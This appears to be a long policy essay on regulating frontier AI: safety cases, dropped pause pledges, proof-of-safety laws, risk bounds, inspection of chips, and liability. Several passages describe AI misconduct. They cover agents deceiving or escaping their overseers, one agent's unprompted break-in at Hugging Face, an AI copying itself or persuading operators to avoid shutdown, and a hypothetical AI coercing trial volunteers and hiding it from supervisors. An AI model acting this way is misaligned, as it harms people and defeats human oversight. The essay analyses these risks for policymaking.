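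A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as facts people can trust, and an argument as the rule that connects the two. The simplest argument is that the model is unable to do the harm. A developer can no longer argue this about hacking for a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, so it has to argue that its safeguards prevent the harm.

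Take the risk that a customer uses a model to break into a water company's control system. A short safety case, with invented figures, might begin like this:

- **Claim:** an attacker will almost never get useful help from the model.
- **Evidence:** the model refused 90% of testers' attempts, and a separate monitor stopped 90% of the attempts that the model hadn't refused.
- **Argument:** an attempt has to get past both, so only 1% succeed.

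A reviewer can now check the argument for weak steps. The multiplication is correct because the testers measured the monitor on the attempts that had already fooled the model. If they had measured it on all attempts, the developer would have to assume that the model and the monitor fail independently, as with the car's two sensors.

The larger problem is that attackers can try again. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore has to make a further claim, for example that it closes an account after the first suspicious request and that nobody can easily open 100 accounts. It also needs evidence for that claim, perhaps from testers who tried to register under false names.

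Lee and colleagues include formal methods among their seven families of evidence, along with tests, expert judgment and data from real use. A formal proof could support one step of the case by showing that no answer can leave the server without passing through the monitor, much as the verified kernel in the previous section isolated a helicopter's camera. But the proof wouldn't show that the monitor recognises attacks, so the case as a whole would still rest on tests.

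### What is wrong with AI safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to deploy. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not merely because planes don't crash in tests.

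They also criticize particular arguments. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. In the water company example, this would mean presenting the two 90% figures and leaving the reader to infer that the model is safe. Writing out the argument would have exposed the mistake about repeated attempts.

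Safety engineers call the result of such shortcuts "paper safety", a document that people write to confirm a decision they have already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for AI on similar grounds and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers do collect evidence throughout development when they prepare a safety case properly.

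Lee and colleagues doubt that the classical method would fit even if AI developers followed it. Engineers specify what a reactor's control system should do and then build it, whereas AI developers train a model and then find out what it can do. A hospital or government office that uses somebody else's model also faces the risk that the supplier will update it after the safety case is finished. Where there is no agreed right answer, people often argue only that the system is no worse than what it replaces, which may never have been safe.

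The two criticisms are compatible. A developer can record that it removed virology papers from the training data and why, which is the kind of decision Feakins and colleagues want to see, but it still has to test the finished model to learn whether the removal worked. OpenAI's proposal would meet part of Feakins and colleagues' objection, because a developer would have to produce a safety case before continuing a training run instead of waiting until release. But the developer would need evidence about abilities the model doesn't have yet, so its argument would depend heavily on predictions.

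A law that required safety cases would have to specify who judges them. A company that approves its own safety case has a strong incentive to find it convincing. An outside reviewer could ask about the hundred attempts, but only with access to the tests and the authority to reject the case.

### Promises to stop

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared three of the first safety policies from AI companies. It found that all three set conditions for halting both development and deployment if the developer's safeguards were insufficient. Each company would have had to apply the conditions to itself.

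In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for this change is that if one company pauses, a less careful one may take the lead. But any company in a close race could make the same argument, which suggests that voluntary pledges fail when they are most needed.

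The state laws wouldn't have prevented the change. They require a developer to follow its published framework, but the developer may revise the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public would learn that the pledge was gone.

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an AI accord with President Trump. It is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The companies later agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that by 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The controls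 should, among other things, stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. This is a sensible aim after the break-in at Hugging Face, but the published milestones do not specify what evidence would show that a company has achieved it.

The administration has also ruled out imposing a legal requirement. An executive order from June 2026 set up a scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation. The United States and China agreed that month to hold a dialogue on AI, but this doesn't by itself oblige developers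 to do anything.

### Who would forbid a release?

California came close to doing so in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. According to LegiPlex's summary, the bill also included a yearly independent audit. Illinois enacted one two years later. Legislators softened SB 1047 before passing it. An earlier version required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and the final one required only "reasonable care".

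Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. But he agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

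A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, so the size threshold alone is unlikely to have been his decisive objection to SB 1047. It probably mattered more that SB 1047 would have forbidden some releases, which SB 53 doesn't do. New York's legislators removed a similar prohibition when they amended the RAISE Act. Illinois passed its audit requirement almost unanimously, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws, but its act doesn't forbid releases either.

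More politicians began to propose such a power in the second half of 2026. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state laws. By 4 December, Congress had three serious proposals that included a power to block, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws, and one would introduce licences. Only one of the three had a Republican backer, which matters because Trump can veto any bill that passes.

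*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need dozens of Republican votes. Hashim and colleagues note that the licensing bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the government has more say over releases in practice than the June order suggests.

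A power to block a model is still very different from a ban on releasing any model without proof of safety, because the government has to prove the danger. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has given members of Congress. The bill would require tests, published safety plans and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. To stop a model, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge that there is a foreseeable risk of the model soon causing a catastrophe on the scale defined in California's law. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

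Under this draft, a model that nobody understands could go on sale because the government couldn't show that it was dangerous. A rule that required guarantees would block the sale until the developer showed that the model was safe. OpenAI's November proposal that developers demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before each capability threshold is closer to such a rule, but it doesn't specify what would be sufficient, and a good set of test results might be enough.

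A review deadline can also shift the burden from the developer to the government. A bill by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler would require developers to submit their models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk. An unfinished review would therefore have the same effect as approval, whereas a gatekeeper withholds approval when it can't find a proof.

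Some politicians would rather have the power to stop a system after something goes wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act, also sponsored by a member of each party, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Incidents during structured testing wouldn't count, and the agent that broke into Hugging Face started out in a test. This kind of power is easier to support than a ban because it affects nobody until an incident occurs.

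### What voters have been asked

In one exit poll in November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in how they had voted for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The wording combines AI with data centers, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers. Many of them may therefore have been thinking about electricity bills rather than AI escaping human control. The poll shows that AI matters to voters, but it doesn't show which rules they want.

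Hashim and colleagues report a poll for the newsletter Transformer, which found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown of AI. This is more relevant, since supporting a slowdown means accepting that some products will come later. But people can support a slowdown without having a view on what evidence should end it.

In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on superhuman AI, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Because the figure combines these two views, it doesn't show how many people would accept superhuman AI if it came with a safety guarantee.

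Also, few respondents are likely to have had a mathematical proof in mind. People commonly call a medicine proven safe after clinical trials, which provide statistical evidence and sometimes miss rare side effects. A legislator who wanted to meet these voters' request would still have to choose what level of assurance to require, and a requirement modelled on medicines would demand much less than a proof.

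## What would a law that demanded guarantees have to contain?

A law requiring proof of safety would have to specify which systems need proof, what counts as proof, who examines it, and what happens if a developer has none. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several answers, all of which put the burden of proof on the developer.

### Who would have to prove what

Dalrymple and colleagues make the most general demand. They don't name an agency, propose a penalty or set the threshold above which developers would have to show that their systems are safe.

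In *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called for licences under which developers of the most powerful systems would have to prove them suitable for release. Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) turned this into tiers based on how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy (it carries out many-step tasks without much human oversight), generality (it handles a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (it matches human experts). A system with two would need a numerical bound on the risk of major harm. A system with all three would need a mathematical proof that people can control it, including that it will never resist being turned off.

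*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, went further. Bengio and Russell, who also worked on Dalrymple's framework, contributed to the article, which concerns agents that plan over long periods far better than people do. If such an agent tries to maximise a reward that people can withhold, it has a strong reason to deceive them or take control away from them, and tests are unlikely to reveal this. According to a summary of the article, CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, testers can learn whether an agent would escape human control only by giving it an opportunity, which it may use. A fake opportunity is safer, but a capable agent may notice that it is fake. Cohen and his colleagues conclude that nobody should build such agents.

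| Proposal | Trigger | Evidence | Who judges it | If there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple and colleagues | A threshold of risk or capability, left open | Quantitative guarantee | Left open, though regulators and the public could challenge the assumptions | Left open |
| Future of Life Institute, second tier | Two of the three properties | Bound on the risk of major harm | Authorities in each country of use | No release in that country |
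| Future of Life Institute, third tier | All three properties | Formal verification, after approval of a safety plan before training | The same, and the developer's home authority for the plan | No release in that country |
| Future of Life Institute, fourth tier | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | None would be enough | Countries jointly, by lifting the cap | No training or release |
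| Cohen and colleagues | Sufficiently capable long-term planning | None; tests can't settle it | Governments, through mandatory reports and production controls | Nobody may build it |

The institute put OpenAI's o3 model in the second tier in February 2025. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without anyone directing it, so the model behind it would probably belong in the third tier.

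Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute published a revised version of the tiers in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*. For systems with all three properties, the revision requires a safety case "guaranteeing bounded risk" instead of formal verification, which would be stronger evidence. Developers must also show that the system is aligned with human values, a property that is much harder to define.

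### The choices a legislator can't avoid

The law would first have to set a threshold for which systems it covers. Legislators can measure training compute more easily than autonomy, but a developer can stay under a compute limit by training a small model on the answers of a large one. Aguirre would count the large model's training as well. A small model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, trained with the help of one that took 9 × 10²⁶, would count as 1.1 × 10²⁷ and exceed the cap. Even then, training compute doesn't measure how long a model works on each task after release. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI agents, proposes regulating them by the sequences of actions they carry out on their own. This measure is closer to the danger, but a developer may not know in advance how long its customers will leave an agent running.

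Next, somebody has to decide which harms count and how much risk is acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) leaves this decision to the state, and leaves developers to show that they stay within the limits. A law could set a separate maximum frequency for each size of accident, for example one accident in a century that kills ten people and one in a million years that kills 10,000. Experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) favoured quantitative tiers like these, with systematic qualitative modelling where numbers can't be obtained.

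A developer who writes her own specification will be tempted to choose one that makes the proof easy. But a legislature can't write it for her, since even the specification of a small kernel like seL4 ran to thousands of lines. It might work for the regulator to list the required properties in ordinary language, the developer to formalise them, and outsiders to look for cases where the formal version differs from the regulator's list. Ammann adds that a specification reflects choices about acceptable risk, and that the people affected should regard those choices as legitimate. ARIA's programme includes research on how groups with different attitudes to risk could agree on a specification.

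Checking a certificate is easy, but the regulator also needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system in use. It could require a cryptographic fingerprint of the certified files and a way to confirm that the developer's servers run those files. A developer that wants to keep the files secret could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets one party convince another that a valid proof exists without revealing its contents. According to Ammann, researchers still have to adapt this technique to systems of the necessary size.

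Developers also update their models often, and every round of retraining invalidates a certificate that covers the network itself. If the certificate instead covers a gatekeeper around the network, the developer can retrain the network without changing the gatekeeper. The law should therefore require a new proof whenever something that the old one covers or assumes has changed. An expiry date would deal with changes in the outside world, which can make an assumption false even if the developer has changed nothing.

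The last choice is whether a company needs permission to use a model on its own computers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguished licences to release a model from licences to develop one, and warned that release licences alone may be inadequate for models that can cause large-scale harm. A development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. Any proof it required would have to be about the isolation of the computers, since the network would not be finished yet.

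### One catastrophe in a million years

Suppose a law allows an AI system to cause at most one catastrophe in a million years, and the system takes a billion actions a year. If each action causes a catastrophe with a probability of at most *p*, the probability of at least one catastrophe in a year is at most 10⁹ × *p*. This is true by the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is never more than the sum of their individual chances, whether or not the events are independent. The law allows a probability of 10⁻⁶ a year, so *p* may be at most 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a quadrillion.

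Tests can't establish this figure. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer would need three quadrillion representative trials without a failure, which is three million years of normal use.

Using several safeguards in sequence might, in theory, make failure rare enough. If three safeguards each fail once in 100,000 actions, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in 10¹⁵ actions. But suppose that one action in a billion contains something that defeats all three, such as a trick that none of their designers thought of. Then the limit on the probability of failure per action can be no lower than 10⁻⁹. Over a billion actions, the union bound rises to 1, so it no longer limits the probability of failure.

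Even with a proof, the bound on risk can't be smaller than the chance that one of the proof's assumptions is false. A one in 1,000 chance that the checker has a flaw the AI can exploit is a thousand times the risk the law allows for the year.

However, the allowance can vary between actions. Suppose engineers can prove that all but 1,000 of the billion actions have no access to anything dangerous, because they only edit files in an isolated folder. The remaining 1,000 can then share the whole allowance, or 10⁻⁹ each. Keeping an AI away from dangerous equipment is much easier than making each use of that equipment a million times safer. The assumptions behind the isolation proof would still have to hold with near certainty.

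A legislator also has to decide whether the ceiling applies to each system or to all systems combined. If 20 systems each cause one catastrophe every million years, the country can expect one every 50,000 years.

### Aircraft and reactors

Aviation authorities do the same division. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the target for all of an aircraft's systems as less than one accident in ten million flying hours. Dividing this among 100 failures that could each destroy the aircraft allows each a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Sassofia (2024), a firm that trains aviation staff, explains that the rule-makers "arbitrarily" assumed there were about 100 such failures because nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the overall target without analysing all its systems together.

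Regulators don't require a failure probability where calculating one makes no sense. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts evacuation equipment from the probability rule because too many different things can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate how likely a failure is. Manufacturers must instead include particular design features or demonstrate the equipment's reliability. Most of what a general-purpose AI does also happens in circumstances too varied for such a calculation, unlike the operation of a hydraulic pump.

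Aviation regulators don't assign a failure probability to software either, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. Instead, the DO-178C standard sets objectives for how engineers write and check the code, and the most critical software has to meet 71 of them. Its 2011 supplement, DO-333, explains when a formal proof counts towards these objectives. The method has to be sound, and the applicant has to justify every assumption. A proof can then replace some reviews and tests, and Airbus had already replaced some unit tests this way on the A380. But engineers still have to test the finished program on the actual computer, because a proof about the code may rest on a wrong model of the hardware. No aviation rule requires a proof, so a law that required one for AI would go beyond the example its supporters most often cite.

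The nuclear figures are less strict than those supporters suggest. The Future of Life Institute writes that American plants may operate only if government-appointed experts approve a study that puts the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, regulators' staff suggested that figure for serious accidents in 1973. But in 1980 the commission's safety advisers proposed a goal of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for a large-scale fuel melt, which is a hundred times higher. Because of sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures, they doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with great confidence, so they also proposed a goal for containing the radiation after a melt. The commission has since insisted that its safety goals are not limits.

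Some of the advisers' other ideas would suit an AI law. They proposed two numbers for each risk, an upper limit that no plant may exceed and a lower goal. Operators would have to keep reducing the risk as long as this was cost-effective, tentatively spending up to $1 million per delayed cancer death avoided and $5 million per early death avoided. The advisers gave large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. One accident that kills 10,000 people would count as much as 63,000 accidents that kill one person each.

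Both regimes took decades to build. Congress required "adequate protection" from nuclear accidents in 1954 without defining it. Nobody had a method for calculating the risk of a reactor until 1975, and the commission adopted its final goals only in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. In aviation, the guidance on failure probabilities dates from 1982. Experts drafted a revision in 2002, according to Wikipedia's *AC 25.1309-1*, but the Federal Aviation Administration didn't formally issue a new version until 2024. Accidents often prompted new rules. The European think tank CFG notes that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several had failed.

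This history partly supports legislating before the mathematics is ready. For two decades, regulators licensed reactors by making worst-case assumptions about a list of hypothetical accidents and requiring several layers of protection. But they could list those accidents because they understood reactor physics, and they didn't have to worry that a reactor would search for gaps in the list, as a highly capable AI might. Aviation can also learn from its failures. Airliners that together fly 50 million hours a year could have five fatal system failures a year and still meet the target, and investigators would study each one. A large enough AI catastrophe might leave no opportunity to revise the rules.

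### Would the rule be a ban?

A law that demanded guarantees would, at least for now, keep general-purpose models off the market, however well they did in tests. No developer can prove that a large language model is robust to malicious use, since nobody can define that robustness precisely.

Parts of the Future of Life Institute's third tier are achievable. Engineers could prove that a circuit cuts the power to a data centre whenever an operator sends the right signal, whatever the AI outputs. But they couldn't prove that the AI will never resist being turned off, because it might copy itself elsewhere beforehand or persuade the operator not to send the signal.

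The Future of Life Institute accepts that much of this would stay off the market, but replies that more limited "Tool AI" could deliver almost all the benefits that people expect from AGI, such as better cancer diagnosis and safer roads. It doesn't estimate what people would lose. A better reply is that the ban wouldn't have to be permanent. Developers could sell a product once they had a proof, which would give them a reason to pay for research on proofs that they don't have today.

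If billions of dollars depend on a certificate that nobody can honestly supply, developers will press the regulator to accept something weaker under the same name. Legislators who want a ban would do better to enact one openly, as Cohen and his colleagues propose for long-term planning agents. Those who don't want a ban could require proofs for the components that can have them, such as isolation, access controls and off-switches, and numerical bounds where engineers can list the possible failures. They would then have to decide whether to allow the rest of the system without any guarantee, which is a political decision about risk that a theorem can't settle.

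### Incumbents, regulators and wrong specifications

Licences can protect the companies that already have them from competition. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that his company supported licensing requirements, which a sceptic could take as a sign that OpenAI would benefit. But Jason Matheny, who headed the research institute RAND and had no model to sell, also asked the Senate for licensing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* points out that only a few developers would bear the compliance cost. Small companies would avoid it, but one that wanted to compete with those developers would need an expensive certificate before it had earned anything.

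Proofs are fairer to small developers than other evidence, because a checker applies the same test to a start-up's certificate as to OpenAI's. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the cost per system to fall once good specifications and tools exist, whereas a developer has to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new model. Public funding for open-source tools, like ARIA's, would help. Large developers would keep the one advantage of owning the AI that is best at finding proofs.

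Regulators would have less expertise than the companies they regulate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats this as a reason to make developers show that their systems are safe, since developers have more information about those systems and get it earlier, and even experts can't yet specify rules that would reliably make AI safe. The agency then has to find the weak points in a developer's argument instead of inventing safe practices itself. It still needs people who can recognise a bad assumption, and even an experienced agency can miss one.

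When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would respond to a certain malfunction within about four seconds. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification to Boeing's own employees. In 2018 and 2019, crews on two flights could not regain control after the malfunction, and 346 people died. Congress responded with a law in 2020, and the agency now emphasises that applicants should clearly document how a system can fail and how quickly pilots would have to react. Boeing's mistaken assumption was about human behaviour, and a world model for a chatbot would contain far more assumptions of that kind.

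This is also the best argument for the objection that a proof of the wrong property gives false comfort. A minister who hears that a system has been "mathematically verified" may not ask which property was proved. Aviation guidance has long allowed for mistaken specifications. The Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) counts a mistake in the specification as an error, alongside mistakes in design and maintenance. The agency's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) warns that a single technique for making a design safe is "seldom" adequate and that designers usually need two or more. An AI law could likewise require tests and monitoring in addition to the proof, and make the developer publish the specification and assumptions along with the certificate. A proof of the wrong property would then do harm only if people had relaxed the other safeguards because of it.

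### What if other countries don't follow?

A national law can reach foreign developers who want to sell in that country. Under the Future of Life Institute's tiers, authorities in each country where people can use a system must certify it, so a Chinese company would need American approval to serve American customers, and vice versa. Such a law wouldn't stop a foreign company from running the system at home, and an escaped AI or a new pathogen could still endanger everyone.

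The institute answers that an uncontrollable AI threatens the country that builds it more than any rival, so governments will restrain themselves once they understand this. That may be true, but it persuades only a government that believes its own AI is uncontrollable. A government that trusts its engineers, or fears its rival more, would go ahead. It would have less reason to if it could check that the rival had stopped.

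Under Aguirre's plan, any cluster of connected chips that can perform 10¹⁸ operations a second, which takes about 1,000 of the H100 chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would receive reports of all the computing and set the limits, which it could raise if developers offered provable guarantees. At full speed, a single cluster of this size would need about 32 years to perform the 10²⁷ operations at which the ban begins. A hundred clusters just below the permission threshold could do it together in about four months if their owner managed to divide the training among them.

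*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies this kind of decentralised training as a growing problem for inspectors searching for hidden clusters. It describes several overlapping checks. Inspectors would visit suspicious sites, compare buildings with their plans to rule out secret rooms, and install cameras to make sure nobody removes or alters chips. Satellites could look for undeclared data centres, for example by detecting their heat, and suppliers of specialised components could disclose their sales and customers. Many small clusters could evade most of these checks, but whistleblowers and records of each chip's owners would still work.

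*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more doubtful about finding rogue data centres and recommends tracking the chips themselves. This seems the more promising starting point, since very few companies can make advanced chips. Inspectors would still have to account for the millions already sold, and negotiators would have to agree on what counts as an AI chip.

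A law that demands guarantees would have to let inspectors find out what a country's chips are running, because counting the chips shows only how much computing the country could do. Inspectors would have to confirm that the developer has declared each large training run, that the finished model matches its certificate, and that nobody swaps it for another after they leave. A proof certificate helps because a rival government can check it without trusting the developer. The other steps require access to some of a company's most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* offers only an initial sketch of how to verify that all frontier development follows a safety case. It also warns that checks may be very hard to protect against a highly capable AI that tries to defeat them, so it would be easier to set them up before such systems exist.

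As of late 2026, this remains a research programme. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to let each other's inspectors count chips or examine models. ARIA no longer counts on a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers, which Ammann considers less likely than it seemed in 2024. A country that demanded guarantees now would therefore have no way to verify that others did the same.

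## Would liability and insurance push developers towards guarantees?

A country can make developers pay for the harm their AI does without licensing any model in advance. A developer then has a reason to pay for a safety proof if it costs less than the damages the developer expects it to save. The amount saved depends on how courts treat the proof and whether the developer could pay the damages.

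### What a court would make of a proof

Suppose a company sells an AI that sets the doses for a hospital's drug pumps. A gatekeeper sits between the AI and the pumps, and the company has proved that no dose will exceed the maximum a doctor has entered. But a dose below the maximum injures a patient with weak kidneys, and she sues.

Under the law of negligence, the company pays only if it was careless. American courts often apply the Hand formula, by which leaving out a precaution is careless if it would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If the AI's gatekeeper would prevent $2 million of harm once every ten years, an average of $200,000 a year, leaving it out would be careless if it cost $50,000 a year but not if it cost $500,000. The proof is evidence that the company took care, but it doesn't settle the case, because the patient's lawyer would ask why the specification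 ignored her kidneys. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect that certification will almost never decide a negligence case in the United States, but that the records behind it will help the defence.

Under strict liability, the company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. The court doesn't consider whether the company was at fault, so the proof can't help the company by showing that it was careful. The proof still saves the company money by preventing overdoses that would have led to other lawsuits.

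In product liability, the main question is whether the product was defective. The proof helps to rule out one kind of defect, in which the gatekeeper's software departs from its design. But the patient can argue that the design itself was defective because a better one would have taken her kidneys into account. If a competitor sells a gatekeeper with a proof that it takes patients' kidneys into account, she can use that proof as evidence that a safer design was feasible.

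Weil prefers strict liability partly because negligence law requires only well-established safety practices, so it gives developers little reason to look for new ones. Proofs are not an established practice in AI. But he somewhat overstates the point. In 1932, Learned Hand, the judge the formula is named after, held the owners of two tugboats liable for not having working radios that could receive storm warnings, although most tugs had none. A court could similarly hold a developer liable for not using a verified gatekeeper once it is cheap, but not for failing to prove that a chatbot is harmless, because nobody can supply such a proof.

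Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could dramatically increase what potential victims pay to insure themselves against injury, and that the extra safety might not be worth the cost.

### A trillion dollars of harm

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $1 billion. If its developer can pay at most $100 billion before it goes bankrupt (lawyers call such a company judgment-proof), its expected liability is only $100 million. A proof that removed the risk for $300 million would be worth the price to the public, but the developer would lose $200 million by buying it.

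The gap also distorts the choice between safety measures. Better containment might reduce the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion. That would save the public $800 million on average, but the developer would save nothing because it would go bankrupt either way.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is 160 times what this developer could pay. The article proposes making frontier AI companies jointly liable for whatever one of them can't pay, which would give them a reason to monitor each other. A company might then insist that its competitors prove their containment works. But ten companies of this size could pay only $1 trillion in total.

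### Making near misses expensive

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. They would owe punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' losses, when their AI does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more.

He imagines an AI that runs a clinical trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying this AI also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

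This rule would reward a numerical bound more directly than any other in this section. If the developer could show that the chance of catastrophe was at most one in a million, the $2 billion would fall to $1 million. However, the jury would consider that bound just after the AI had done something its developer didn't expect, so jurors would have good reason to doubt the assumptions behind it.

American law is a serious obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the award in this example is 200 times the victims' losses. In 2003, the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the losses or more would be constitutional. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limit on the size of awards. Estimating the 0.2% would also be very difficult. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such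 an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury knows more than a regulator did beforehand because it has seen how the system failed.

The $2 billion award is also large enough only if every developer who takes such a risk ends up in court. If one in ten of these systems causes a minor accident that reveals the risk, the award has to be $20 billion to make developers bear the whole risk. If only one in 100 does, it has to be $200 billion, which is more than the developer in the earlier example could pay. Weil accepts that his method doesn't work well when such accidents are unlikely.

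Developers might also prevent the warnings without preventing the catastrophe. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil conceded that liability could create a strong incentive to do this. A developer could do it with a narrow proof, such as a proof that the AI sends volunteers only texts that a doctor has approved. That would prevent this lawsuit but leave the AI just as willing to deceive people elsewhere. Weil would therefore make punitive damages depend heavily on how far preventing the smaller harm also reduces the risk of the larger one.

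The other half of his proposal is compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer couldn't deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to cover itself. It would therefore start paying for the risk on the day of deployment, even if no accident ever happened. But several states, including California and New York, don't allow insurance against punitive damages. Unless those states changed this, insurers there would have no reason to charge for the catastrophic risk that those damages represent.

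Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure developers instead and charge each a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk. For the model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $1 billion. If the experts lowered their estimate to 1 in 10,000 because of a proof, the developer would save $900 million, whether or not it could have paid for a catastrophe. The fee would give developers a reason to seek guarantees before a near miss occurs, but the scheme relies on experts to recognise a good proof and to give honest estimates.

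### What became of California's safe harbour

A safe harbour reduces liability for companies that meet a standard. Whether it creates demand for proofs depends on the standard. If a set of tests costs $1 million, a proof costs $50 million and both earn the same protection, developers will buy the tests.

California's SB 813 began as a very generous safe harbour and ended up as something else:

| Version | What certification or an audit does for a developer in court |
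|---|---|
| Draft of March 2025 | Defeats claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Makes the court presume that the developer took due care, until someone produces evidence to the contrary |
| Act signed in September 2026 | Counts as evidence, but doesn't decide the case |

The first draft of California's SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that these organisations would compete for customers by lowering their standards. Certified developers would also have had little reason to do more than the certificate required. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified software for self-driving cars but uses it anyway. A pedestrian is killed, and her family can't sue because the software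 was certified.

A later draft would have created a state commission to write minimum and "advanced" safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators removed the commission on 24 August 2026, and the software industry group BSA welcomed its removal.

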